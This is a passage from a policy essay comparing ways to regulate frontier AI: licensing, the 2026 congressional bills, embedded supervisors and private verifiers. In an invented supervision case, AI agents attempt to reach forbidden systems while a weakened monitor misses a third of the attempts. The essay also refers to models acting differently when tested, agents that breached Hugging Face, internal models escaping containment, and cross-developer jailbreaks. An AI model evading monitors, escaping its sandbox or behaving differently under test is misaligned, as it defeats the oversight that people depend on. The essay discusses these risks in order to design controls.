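3. Government staff or an approved outside body repeat the most important tests and try to defeat the safeguards, using the version that the company intends to release.
4. Officials compare the results with the published standard. They may approve the model, approve it on conditions (for instance, that only vetted customers can use its hacking abilities) or refuse, giving written reasons.
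5. After a refusal, the company can reapply, appeal within the agency, or sue.
6. After an approval, it must report incidents and significant changes, and the authority can suspend or withdraw the licence.

This outline leaves important choices open, including what happens if officials miss their deadline. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, an understaffed agency can stop an industry by doing nothing. If it counts as approval, a company can apply when the agency is busiest and hope the deadline passes. American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A similar rule for AI would guarantee testers a chance to examine each model but require the government to prove its case to stop one.

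Regulators must also decide what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, and an agency that reviewed every adjustment would never finish. If it reviewed only the first version, a company could get a cautious model approved and then train it further. Some test of substantial change seems unavoidable, as do disputes over which updates meet it.

Commenting on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a requirement to pass tests before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the capacity to carry it out. CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute added that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The small number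 of laboratories is the best reason to think approval is feasible, since the agency would have to know only a few companies well.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most detailed proposals on frontier models came at the end of the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them: Schiff's MONITOR Act; the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

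| Bill | Who sets standards | Who tests | Who can block a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, which runs the evaluation system | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding the approval that every covered model needs | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government; its standards are binding | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |
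| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Nobody; there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government, if a model is dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |

Of the three, only MONITOR is a full licensing law. Under SAFE, a company could release a model that met the standards unless the Secretary intervened. But SAFE goes further in its testing, because its evaluators would check models before a company used them internally as well as before release.

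SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability, or how much the developer puts into making them, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The 2023 white paper suggested avoiding large jumps between model generations as a practice that needed further development. Three years later the idea is in a bill with a Republican co-author, but nobody has yet shown how a regulator would measure the rate of capability growth.

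The sponsors describe their bill in more familiar terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which Jacobs's office published in November, Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stressed clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would help settle the question raised by the Hugging Face lawsuit.

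State law was the hardest issue in earlier drafts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act, a predecessor of FRONTIER, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. The version of FRONTIER that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July still aimed at uniform national standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a summary saying the bill would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan's revision lets stronger state laws stand, but Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft, which combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would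 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company would probably prefer one demanding federal law to fifty state ones, so the sponsors may lose some votes and industry support by giving up the override.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an AI Safety Board. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that it would have too much authority. His objection applies at least as well to the other bills, two of which would let the same department run the evaluations and block releases. To address this concern while still giving the federal government power to stop dangerous models, Congress could have one body write the standards and another apply them, or require officials to go to a judge before a block becomes permanent.

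Timing may matter more than any of these differences. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. It gives the regulator time to hire staff and write standards, so shortening it would mean starting with cruder rules. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January must start again in the next one, which Democrats will control.

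### Whether rules would protect the largest companies

Critics have long suspected that big AI companies favour regulation because it would keep out competitors. Compliance has fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with a research budget of $10 billion spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with a budget of $100 million spends 20%. Incumbents also tend to shape the standards, because regulators start from what the leading firms already do. The 2023 white paper had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though it stated that authorship didn't imply an employer's endorsement.

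The usual reply is to exempt smaller firms. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version of FRONTIER used the same compute threshold as SB 53 and reserved its higher tiers for companies that had spent enough on AI development over 36 months. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said this would let smaller innovators build products instead of dealing with red tape. A company that can afford such a training run can probably afford a compliance department. The exemption does less for a firm just below the threshold, which faces a jump in costs as it grows, or for developers who publish their models' weights. A strict standard would burden these open-weight developers most because they can't withdraw a model after release, and some compete with closed companies mainly on price and openness.

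Companies' lobbying is better evidence than theories about their motives. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. A company that wanted regulation as a barrier to entry might have asked for demanding rules, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it arguably made blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that, after an angry reaction from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

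One draft from one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that the critics are worried about the wrong danger. A large developer may gain more from a mild federal law that prevents a stricter one than from strict rules that happen to burden its rivals. That is a reason to watch who drafts the standards, but only a weak argument against having them.

### A standard nobody knows how to write

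The main argument for monitoring AI before regulating it is that researchers don't yet know which safeguards work. This uncertainty is a harder problem for licensing, because a licence seems to require that knowledge. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work."

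Supporters reply that some requirements make sense under almost any theory of what makes AI dangerous. A developer should protect its weights from theft, be able to shut a model down, keep records of what its agents do, and test a model before giving it access to the internet. Much of the white paper's list consists of required procedures like these. But a company can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model. Procedural standards set a minimum of care, and officials shouldn't present an approval based on them as proof of safety.

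A more ambitious reply is that an imperfect test can still be worth using. Suppose that ten of the next hundred models are dangerous, and that a test detects seven of them but also wrongly flags a fifth of the ninety harmless ones, or eighteen. Officials who rely on the test will let three dangerous models through, but without it they would let through all ten. The test therefore prevents seven dangerous releases and causes eighteen needless delays, about two and a half for each dangerous release prevented. Almost anyone would accept that trade-off if "dangerous" meant helping someone cause a pandemic, but hardly anyone would if it meant a few more phishing emails.

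So the case for approval is much stronger for a short list of extreme harms than for AI risk in general, and a statute ought to specify which harms it covers. The example also assumes that officials know roughly how often their test is wrong. They don't know this for abilities that nobody has thought to test, or for models that behave differently when they detect a test. Some supporters would then put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. That position is coherent, but if no developer can show this, the licensing requirement becomes a ban, and its advocates should say so.

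### What American courts would allow

An approval regime in the United States almost certainly needs an act of Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, provides only for voluntary review. In August, five Democratic senators, including Warner and Schiff, wrote to the administration that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) presented the letter as a response to unpredictable oversight and opaque standards.

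The First Amendment is the least predictable obstacle. Courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, and software may count as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to post encryption code online, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the courts never settled the question. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

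Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument. A licence aimed at what a model can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen, would have a fair chance of surviving a free-speech challenge under the reasoning in *Corley*, but one that depended on the opinions in a model's output would have almost none. Developers who publish weights or research code probably have a better free-speech claim than those who only sell access to a running service.

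If judges did treat a release as speech, Congress could improve the law's chances in court by adding procedural safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, allowed officials to review films in advance only if they decided quickly, went to court themselves to stop a showing and got a prompt ruling from a judge. ARI's proposed emergency order comes close to this model, because officials would soon have to go to a judge to keep it in force. An open-ended review would fall short because it sets no deadline for a decision.

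Ordinary administrative law also limits regulators. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the record, and can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. Before withdrawing a licence, an agency must normally give the holder written warning and a chance to comply, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health or safety requires otherwise. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so a phrase like "unacceptably dangerous" would invite litigation unless Congress defined it or expressly left the judgement to the agency.

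In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial, which the agency's own judges couldn't give them. An AI regulator may also have to sue in federal court to collect some fines. Refusing a licence seems less likely to require a jury trial because it isn't a fine, which may make approval regimes more attractive to legislators who want a system that works quickly.

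### What officials might ask for in return

An official who can delay a product worth billions can ask for things unrelated to safety. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD export certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Federal export law forbids charging a fee for a licence application, and lawyers questioned whether the deal was legal, but the companies had more to gain by paying than by suing. Officials who grant AI licences could seek similar deals, such as a share of revenue, a discount for the military, or a model that describes the president more favourably.

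American law offers some protection against abuse of regulatory power. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use regulatory threats to punish or suppress speech they dislike. In land-use cases, the Court has also required that conditions on a building permit relate to the harm the building would cause and be roughly proportionate to it. Congress could write the same test into an AI statute, so that any condition on a model's release had to reduce a danger listed in the statute. It could also require regulators to publish reasons for each decision and meet fixed deadlines, which would give them less leverage over developers.

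Supporters of licensing can also point out that companies already need a form of permission. The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that the administration later approved the broad launch. No statute set the criteria, so OpenAI had no published standard to hold officials to. A licence with written grounds for refusal would give officials less room for extortion than this informal arrangement, though more than if they had no say over releases.

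The right to sue still protects developers less than it appears to. A developer will need the same office to approve its later models, and it may win in court only after a year, when the model in dispute is obsolete. Most companies would rather accept an improper condition and keep quiet. A statute could partly fix this by voiding any condition that the agency hadn't published and by letting competitors or members of the public, who have less to fear from the licensing office, challenge such conditions.

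## The case for supervision by officials with discretion

Under a licensing system, the government makes most of its judgements in one decision, usually just before a model is released, and officials need a standard to apply. Wills would instead have public servants who know a company well make these judgements throughout the life of its models. The idea comes from banking, where officials can read internal papers and question staff even when they don't suspect anyone of breaking the law.

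Discretion is the more controversial half of the proposal, the other being access, and Wills defends it on three grounds. Officials can change what they look for without waiting for new regulations. They can match their response to the problem, starting with advice. Companies have a reason to be open if openness earns them lighter treatment. A government could build up expertise now, hold off on rigid rules, and tighten control quickly if serious risks appeared.

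### When officials should have this much power

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise an industry only if supervision could achieve their goal, no other form of regulation can, and the goal matters more than the dangers of giving public servants discretion.

Wills argues that supervision has no adequate alternative because AI changes too fast for fixed rules, the worst risks are still too speculative to justify strict ones, and lawsuits deal badly with harm to a whole society. This claim seems too sweeping for some dangers. A plain rule that developers must protect their model weights from theft, for example, might work with little discretion. The test of whether an adequate alternative exists makes more sense if governments apply it to each danger separately. Applied this way, it also implies that officials should lose their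 discretion over a danger once a rule can deal with it.

Whether the goal of supervision outweighs the dangers of discretion depends on how bad one thinks AI accidents could be. The case for supervision, like the case for licences, is therefore strongest for a few extreme harms.

Wills cites aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as evidence that supervision can work even where, as in AI, companies know more than officials do. But a nuclear inspector can draw on decades of agreement about what makes a reactor safe, and AI inspectors have nothing similar. This lack of agreement is a reason to prefer discretion to detailed rules, and also to doubt that either will work very well.

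### How a company comes under supervision

The legal basis for supervision in Wills's proposal is a ban on unsupervised training above a compute threshold. Unlike under the licences in most American proposals, a developer wouldn't have to show that its model is safe before training starts, but it would have to let officials supervise.

Placing officials inside AI companies would largely remove the circular problem in which a regulator can't demand facts about a hidden model until it has shown that the law applies. The officials would already be there when a company planned its next model, including one meant only for its own staff. They would still need other evidence, such as records of chip sales, to catch a developer that trained in secret.

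A compute threshold also grows less reliable as algorithms improve. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Whether a company is covered would not change with each training run, and the law would apply to a small but dangerous model from a big laboratory, though it could miss a small company with an unusually efficient method.

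Officials supervising a company still have to decide which systems deserve the most attention. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes scoring each model by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it can act and one for how many other systems and users it can affect. A powerful model sealed off from the internet would score almost zero, even though an engineer might connect it at any time. Mehta therefore sets a minimum for the second factor in capable models and would have officials recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

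### A year with one company

The company and events below are invented, but the powers are ones that Wills describes or that bank supervisors already have.

In January, a team of fifteen officials receives the developer's regular report on its activities, safety measures and test results, which includes a plan to start training a new model in March. The officials mainly want to know whether the company manages risk competently, for instance who can stop a training run and what would make them do it. They don't try to repeat every test, but some sit in on the safety team's monthly meetings.

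In April, the officials notice that alerts from the software that monitors the company's own AI agents have fallen by half. A manager says the agents are behaving better. One official asks for the logs anyway and interviews an engineer, who explains that a colleague made the monitor less sensitive because it kept raising false alarms.

That answer leads to a deep examination. For three weeks in May, five officials and two outside specialists work at the company's offices, rerunning tests and reading samples of the agents' reasoning. They find that the monitor now misses a third of the agents' attempts to reach forbidden systems.

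The team leader first informally advises the company to restore the old setting and hire more people to review alerts. The officials also describe a better filter they have seen at another developer, which they do not name. Wills sees spreading good practice in this way as one of a supervisor's first jobs. The company restores the old setting everywhere except in its AI research division, where the alerts slow down work. In June, the officials order it in writing to restore the setting there too, and set a deadline.

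By September the new model is ready, but the company hasn't shown that its monitor can keep up with it, so the officials delay the release by three weeks. They could also let hospitals and electricity companies prepare for the model before everyone else gets it, since Wills would allow supervisors to influence the order in which new capabilities spread.

If managers had deleted the logs in April, the officials could have revoked the company's licence. They would hardly ever do this, because it might close the business. Rosenbacke and colleagues roughly estimate that bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest one. But people heed a warning only if they believe an order could follow.

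Other arrangements would probably have missed the problem. A drop in alerts is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, and a government tester who received the finished model in September would have had no particular reason to examine the software that monitored the company's internal agents.

### What continuous and dedicated supervision adds

Supervision is continuous if officials receive information all year instead of only before a release. They might get some figures automatically every day, talk to managers every month and examine the company in depth once or twice a year. Supervision is dedicated if the same officials stay with one company long enough to learn how it works and whom to ask.

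Continuous supervision matters because developers use their most capable models internally before they sell them, so something can go wrong between releases. In the two months before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, an outsider who read the traffic reports every week might have asked the right question, or might have understood the reports no better than the company's engineers did.

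Officials assigned to a single company can more easily notice what is unusual for it. An examiner who visits once a year wouldn't know that the number of alerts had halved. Companies also behave better towards officials they will have to deal with again next month.

Supervision by officials with discretion is expensive per company, but there are few frontier developers. Assigning twenty officials to each of five companies would take a hundred people. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $50 million a year, which a government could recover through fees on the developers.

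The officials can read most documents remotely, so they don't need to be based in the company's offices, as resident inspectors are at American nuclear plants. They should probably examine model weights on site, though, so that there is no second copy to steal. They would still depend heavily on what the company chose to write down and show them, because fifteen people can't read everything that several thousand employees and their AI agents produce, and managers can always talk in person without leaving a record.

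Supervisory teams that each know one company may also miss a danger common to all the companies. Mehta's example is a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that works on several developers' systems before any one company's review can address it. So supervisors should sometimes examine the same question at every developer at once.

Anthropic has adopted something close to the information-gathering half of supervision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), its chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators had begun work by November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included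 embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation.

Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but argue it leaves out what makes bank supervision effective. A bank doesn't pay its supervisor directly, so it can't stop paying after a disagreement. The supervisor can also escalate a concern through known steps that end in a power to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a common fund and let them block training runs above a compute threshold, releases above a capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. A contract could create these powers without a new law. But they think lasting supervision will need a statute, because a company facing a stop that threatened years of work could withdraw from the contract.

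### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Supervisors with discretion still need some legal duty to hold a company to. *From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and four co-authors, proposes starting with principles, which are broad duties that state a goal, rather than rules, which state what to do, such as running a named test by a set procedure. Rules are easier for companies to follow and officials can enforce them more cheaply, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but somebody has to judge what they require in each case.

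The law would therefore rely on close oversight at first, and the government would urgently need to hire people who could provide it. A developer might submit a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Officials would assess it and order corrections, while independent bodies tested models and checked that the developer had followed its own policies. As good practice became clearer, the regulator would write more rules.

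Schuett and his co-authors think that the right starting point depends on the safety practice:

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be at first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Specific | Officials can already list what they need to know |
| Letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Fairly specific | Software companies have well-tested programmes to copy |
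| Securing model weights | In between | Security agencies know a lot about theft, but less about attacks peculiar to AI |
| Preventing misuse of models | General | The best techniques keep changing |
| Screening training data for dangerous material | General | Researchers don't yet know which data causes which risks |

A principle could become a rule over time. In a hypothetical case, the law first requires only that developers contain their agents safely during tests. Supervisors then see five companies try five methods, two of which fail. Two years later, the regulator requires one of the methods that worked. California similarly turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty, but in the hypothetical case officials could have stopped a dangerous test in the meantime.

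The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and its authors accept that if some are false, more detailed rules might be better. Several seem true in late 2026. Researchers still understand the risks poorly, and developers employ much of the relevant talent and can tolerate some legal uncertainty.

A more doubtful assumption is that officials can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is often true, just as an editor can recognise a bad novel without being able to write a good one. But the experts who write a safety case want it to succeed, and an official who doesn't know what a safe model requires might not notice what they left out. The assumption that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest supports close oversight, but it doesn't clearly favour principles over rules, because a company may interpret a principle in its own favour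 just as it may find a way around a rule.

American nuclear regulation started with detailed rules and later made more room for principles. AI regulation won't necessarily become more specific over time either, especially if the officials who decide when to write a rule would lose discretion by writing it. A statute could push them to write rules by requiring them to explain every two years why each remaining principle wasn't ready to become one.

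### Why seeing and commanding multiply

Mehta draws from the bank reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis the lesson that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it. Some simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. If government can avert a harm only when somebody finds the problem and somebody then acts, the chance of averting it is the chance of finding the problem multiplied by the chance of acting once it is known. The numbers in this table are invented:

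| Arrangement | Chance of finding the problem | Chance of acting on it | Chance of averting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good watcher with weak powers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Strong powers with poor sight | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| A supervisor with both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

An overseer usually gains most by improving whatever it does worst. If the good watcher becomes ten percentage points better at finding problems, its chance of both finding a problem and acting on it rises only from 0.24 to 0.27. Raising its chance of acting by ten points instead would bring that figure to 0.32. On these numbers, a skilled testing institute without legal powers would gain more from authority than from another team of testers.

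The argument's weak point is its assumption that an overseer can gain power without seeing less. Companies may be more open with a tester who can't punish them. If fear of penalties cuts the supervisor's chance of finding problems from 0.8 to 0.5, the result falls from 0.72 to 0.45, which is still nearly twice what the watcher with weak powers achieves. With powers this strong, the supervisor would do worse than the watcher only if its chance of finding a problem fell below about 0.27.

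Moderate powers are riskier. If a new law raised the chance of action only from 0.3 to 0.4 but frightened companies just as much, the result would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, which is worse than with no new law. A government that gives its testers a little authority may find that companies tell them less, without gaining control over those companies.

Wills hopes that companies will stay open because openness earns them lighter treatment. But leniency also means acting on fewer of the problems found. If officials still had a 0.8 chance of finding a problem but acted on only six in ten of those they found, the chance of a problem being both found and acted on would be 0.48, barely above the stricter supervisor's 0.45.

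A better approach is to punish concealment much more severely than the flaw. Suppose reporting a flaw leads to a delay that costs the company $200 million. If the company hides the flaw, officials have a 40% chance of finding it and imposing the same delay plus a fine. Hiding the flaw saves money on average unless the fine exceeds $300 million. Aviation's protected reporting schemes instead encourage disclosure by making it safer for people to admit mistakes.

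Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, and the calculation leaves out the losses from stopping harmless models. It supports giving supervisors both access and authority, but it can't show how much of either they need.

### The objections Wills concedes

Wills accepts that supervisors may make arbitrary decisions, defer to industry, create uncertainty for companies, take on more and more tasks, and become a target for hackers. He thinks careful design and good staff can keep these dangers small enough for supervision to be worthwhile.

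Arbitrary decisions are hard to prevent because the system is designed to give officials discretion. Mehta's proposal includes a partial remedy from banking called guided discretion, in which officials must respond publicly to a published indicator but don't have to follow it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that others could review them. These records would help against deference too, since captured officials mostly favour companies by not acting.

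Wills would keep the scope of supervision from growing by limiting it to the developers of the most capable systems and to the most serious risks, leaving other problems to other regulators. This is sensible, and Congress could write the limit into a statute without hiring anyone. But Congress would have to resist giving the supervisory office responsibility for privacy, discrimination and other concerns about AI just because it already had access to the companies.

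Wills has a weaker answer for companies that want certainty. Informal guidance helps a developer that already has a relationship with its supervisor, but other companies can't rely on advice they never see. Schuett and his co-authors reply that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with the uncertainty. That seems right for Google, but less so for a start-up just above the threshold.

The remaining replies depend on hiring. To judge a safety case, or to know when a company's explanation is nonsense, government needs people whom developers would gladly employ. It also needs excellent security engineers to protect the information supervisors collect. Wills admits that governments often won't match industry salaries, but hopes that public service and real decision-making power will make up some of the difference. Britain's AI Security Institute provides some evidence for this, having recruited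 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. But supervisory jobs may be harder to fill than the institute's research jobs, because supervisors spend much of the year reading reports and arguing with managers instead of running interesting experiments.

Some defences against capture make recruitment harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for instance, recommend a waiting period before supervisors can go to work for a developer. If an engineer gives up $1 million a year to work for the government, a three-year posting followed by a two-year ban on industry jobs could cost them up to $5 million. Congress could allow supervisors to be paid above the ordinary federal scale, as it already does for bank regulators, but probably not enough to close a gap that large.

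## The case for private examiners under public authority

If government can't pay what AI companies pay, it could leave most of the examining to private bodies that can, and supervise those bodies. American auditing works roughly this way. Private firms audit listed companies, and a board answerable to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inspects the auditors.

### Why leave the work to private bodies

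Most of the people who can test a frontier model properly already work for a company that makes one. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts a good AI engineer's salary at roughly $1 million a year. Thomas grants that Congress could let an agency pay that much, fund itself from industry and skip the usual rulemaking delays, but points out that Congress has never given an agency all three freedoms. Bank regulators come closest, but they pay far less than $1 million. Congress has repeatedly given this combination to self-regulatory organisations, which are industry-funded bodies that make and enforce rules for their members under a public authority.

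Private bodies can also move faster. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which can take years. A private examiner can replace a test as soon as its experts agree that the old one has stopped working. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have several private bodies try different ways of examining AI, because nobody knows which works best.

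Thomas also argues that a private board may be harder for politicians to pressure than any agency, because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

Supporters also argue that government can watch a few examiners more easily than every model. If private examiners carried out fifty evaluations a year, officials could repeat five of them, chosen at random. If an examiner had falsified ten of the fifty, officials would have about a seven in ten chance of repeating at least one of those. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be one in ten, and a single false result may be enough to allow an extreme harm.

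The argument that there are too many firms for government to examine is weaker for AI than for other industries. The body that polices American stockbrokers oversees more than 3,000 firms, far too many for a small government office. There are only about five frontier AI laboratories, so officials could plausibly watch each one directly. The case for private examiners in AI therefore depends mostly on the arguments about pay and speed.

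### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out the most ambitious design, which has five steps.

1. Government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show they are able to deliver that outcome.
3. The law requires each company to buy the services of one of these regulators, though the company may choose which and may switch.
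4. The private regulators write requirements, check that their clients comply and penalise those that don't. They may also invent new tools, such as AI systems that monitor other AI systems.
5. Government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

The regulators compete on price and method while the target stays fixed. They would also be tempted to compete on leniency, and the fifth step is the main safeguard against this. It works well for car crashes, which are common enough to count, but badly for catastrophes. If a strict regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's clients a 3% chance, the strict regulator would have a 90% chance of a decade without one and the lax regulator a 74% chance. Officials could therefore learn very little from a clean decade about which regulator they had. They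 would have to set targets for something they can measure sooner, such as test results, and hope that it tracks the real danger.

The market would also be tiny. If five developers shared three regulators, a regulator with two clients might lose half its income when one left. That gives each client a lot of influence over how strict its regulator is.

### Certification in return for legal protection

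Ball's framework draws mainly on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies that are technically credible and independent of industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them and audits those developers once a year. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.

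Ball defends this protection by comparing AI with the telephone. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks the makers of a technology with so many uses can't sensibly be held liable for everything people do with it. Ball also cites estimates that only about half the money from injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But Ball's proposal lacks the fund that pays victims under the vaccine scheme, so someone harmed by a misused model could have no one to sue who is able to pay.

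The protection doesn't cover harm caused by a company's own use of a model. In March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, Ball said a developer should stay liable if an internal model escapes its secure environment and harms outsiders. Legislators could narrow the protection further by applying it only below $500 million of property damage, or by making it a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could try to rebut.

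The commission could discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body by revoking that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that also certified careless ones. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and officials may be unwilling to use it. If one body certified three of the five leading developers, they would hesitate to expose all three to lawsuits because of one bad audit.

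Advocates have since developed the idea into independent verification organisations, private bodies that government licenses to certify that developers meet a safety level. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout in the files of the Minnesota House of Representatives, describes a version that states could adopt. A public authority would choose the safety goals after hearing from the public, and the verifiers would work out how to test for them. A company that passed would get a seal of approval and perhaps some legal protection. Each state would recognise the others' standards, much as it does their driving licences. Government would have a larger role than in Ball's proposal, where the commission would have no broad power to make rules. Two of the bills before Congress, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, use verifiers of this kind.

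### Hassabis's standards body and the White House version

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body instead of a market. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published in July 2026, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

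The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Once the process proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually add secret ones so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. If the dangers grew serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

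| Design | Who sets the goals | Must developers take part? | Can a developer choose its examiner? | What a developer risks by failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government | Yes | Yes | Penalties from its private regulator |
| Ball's framework | The private bodies, under a government commission | No | Yes | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Independent verification organisations, as in the Minnesota handout | Government | No | Yes | The seal, and any legal protection that comes with it |
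| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself | Not at first | No | At first little; later, the US market |

Hassabis's plan got an unusually warm reception. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was more critical and asked for a precise timetable for making the voluntary review mandatory. The plan gives no date and doesn't specify who would decide that the process had proved reliable. If a body funded by the developers made that decision, the developers would have a strong reason to keep finding problems with the process. Congress could instead make review mandatory on a fixed date unless it voted to wait.

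The White House was already working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes a plan for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. AI companies had complained that the government was delaying their releases in an ad hoc way. The plan would have let them and Wall Street firms help set the safety standards, but it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

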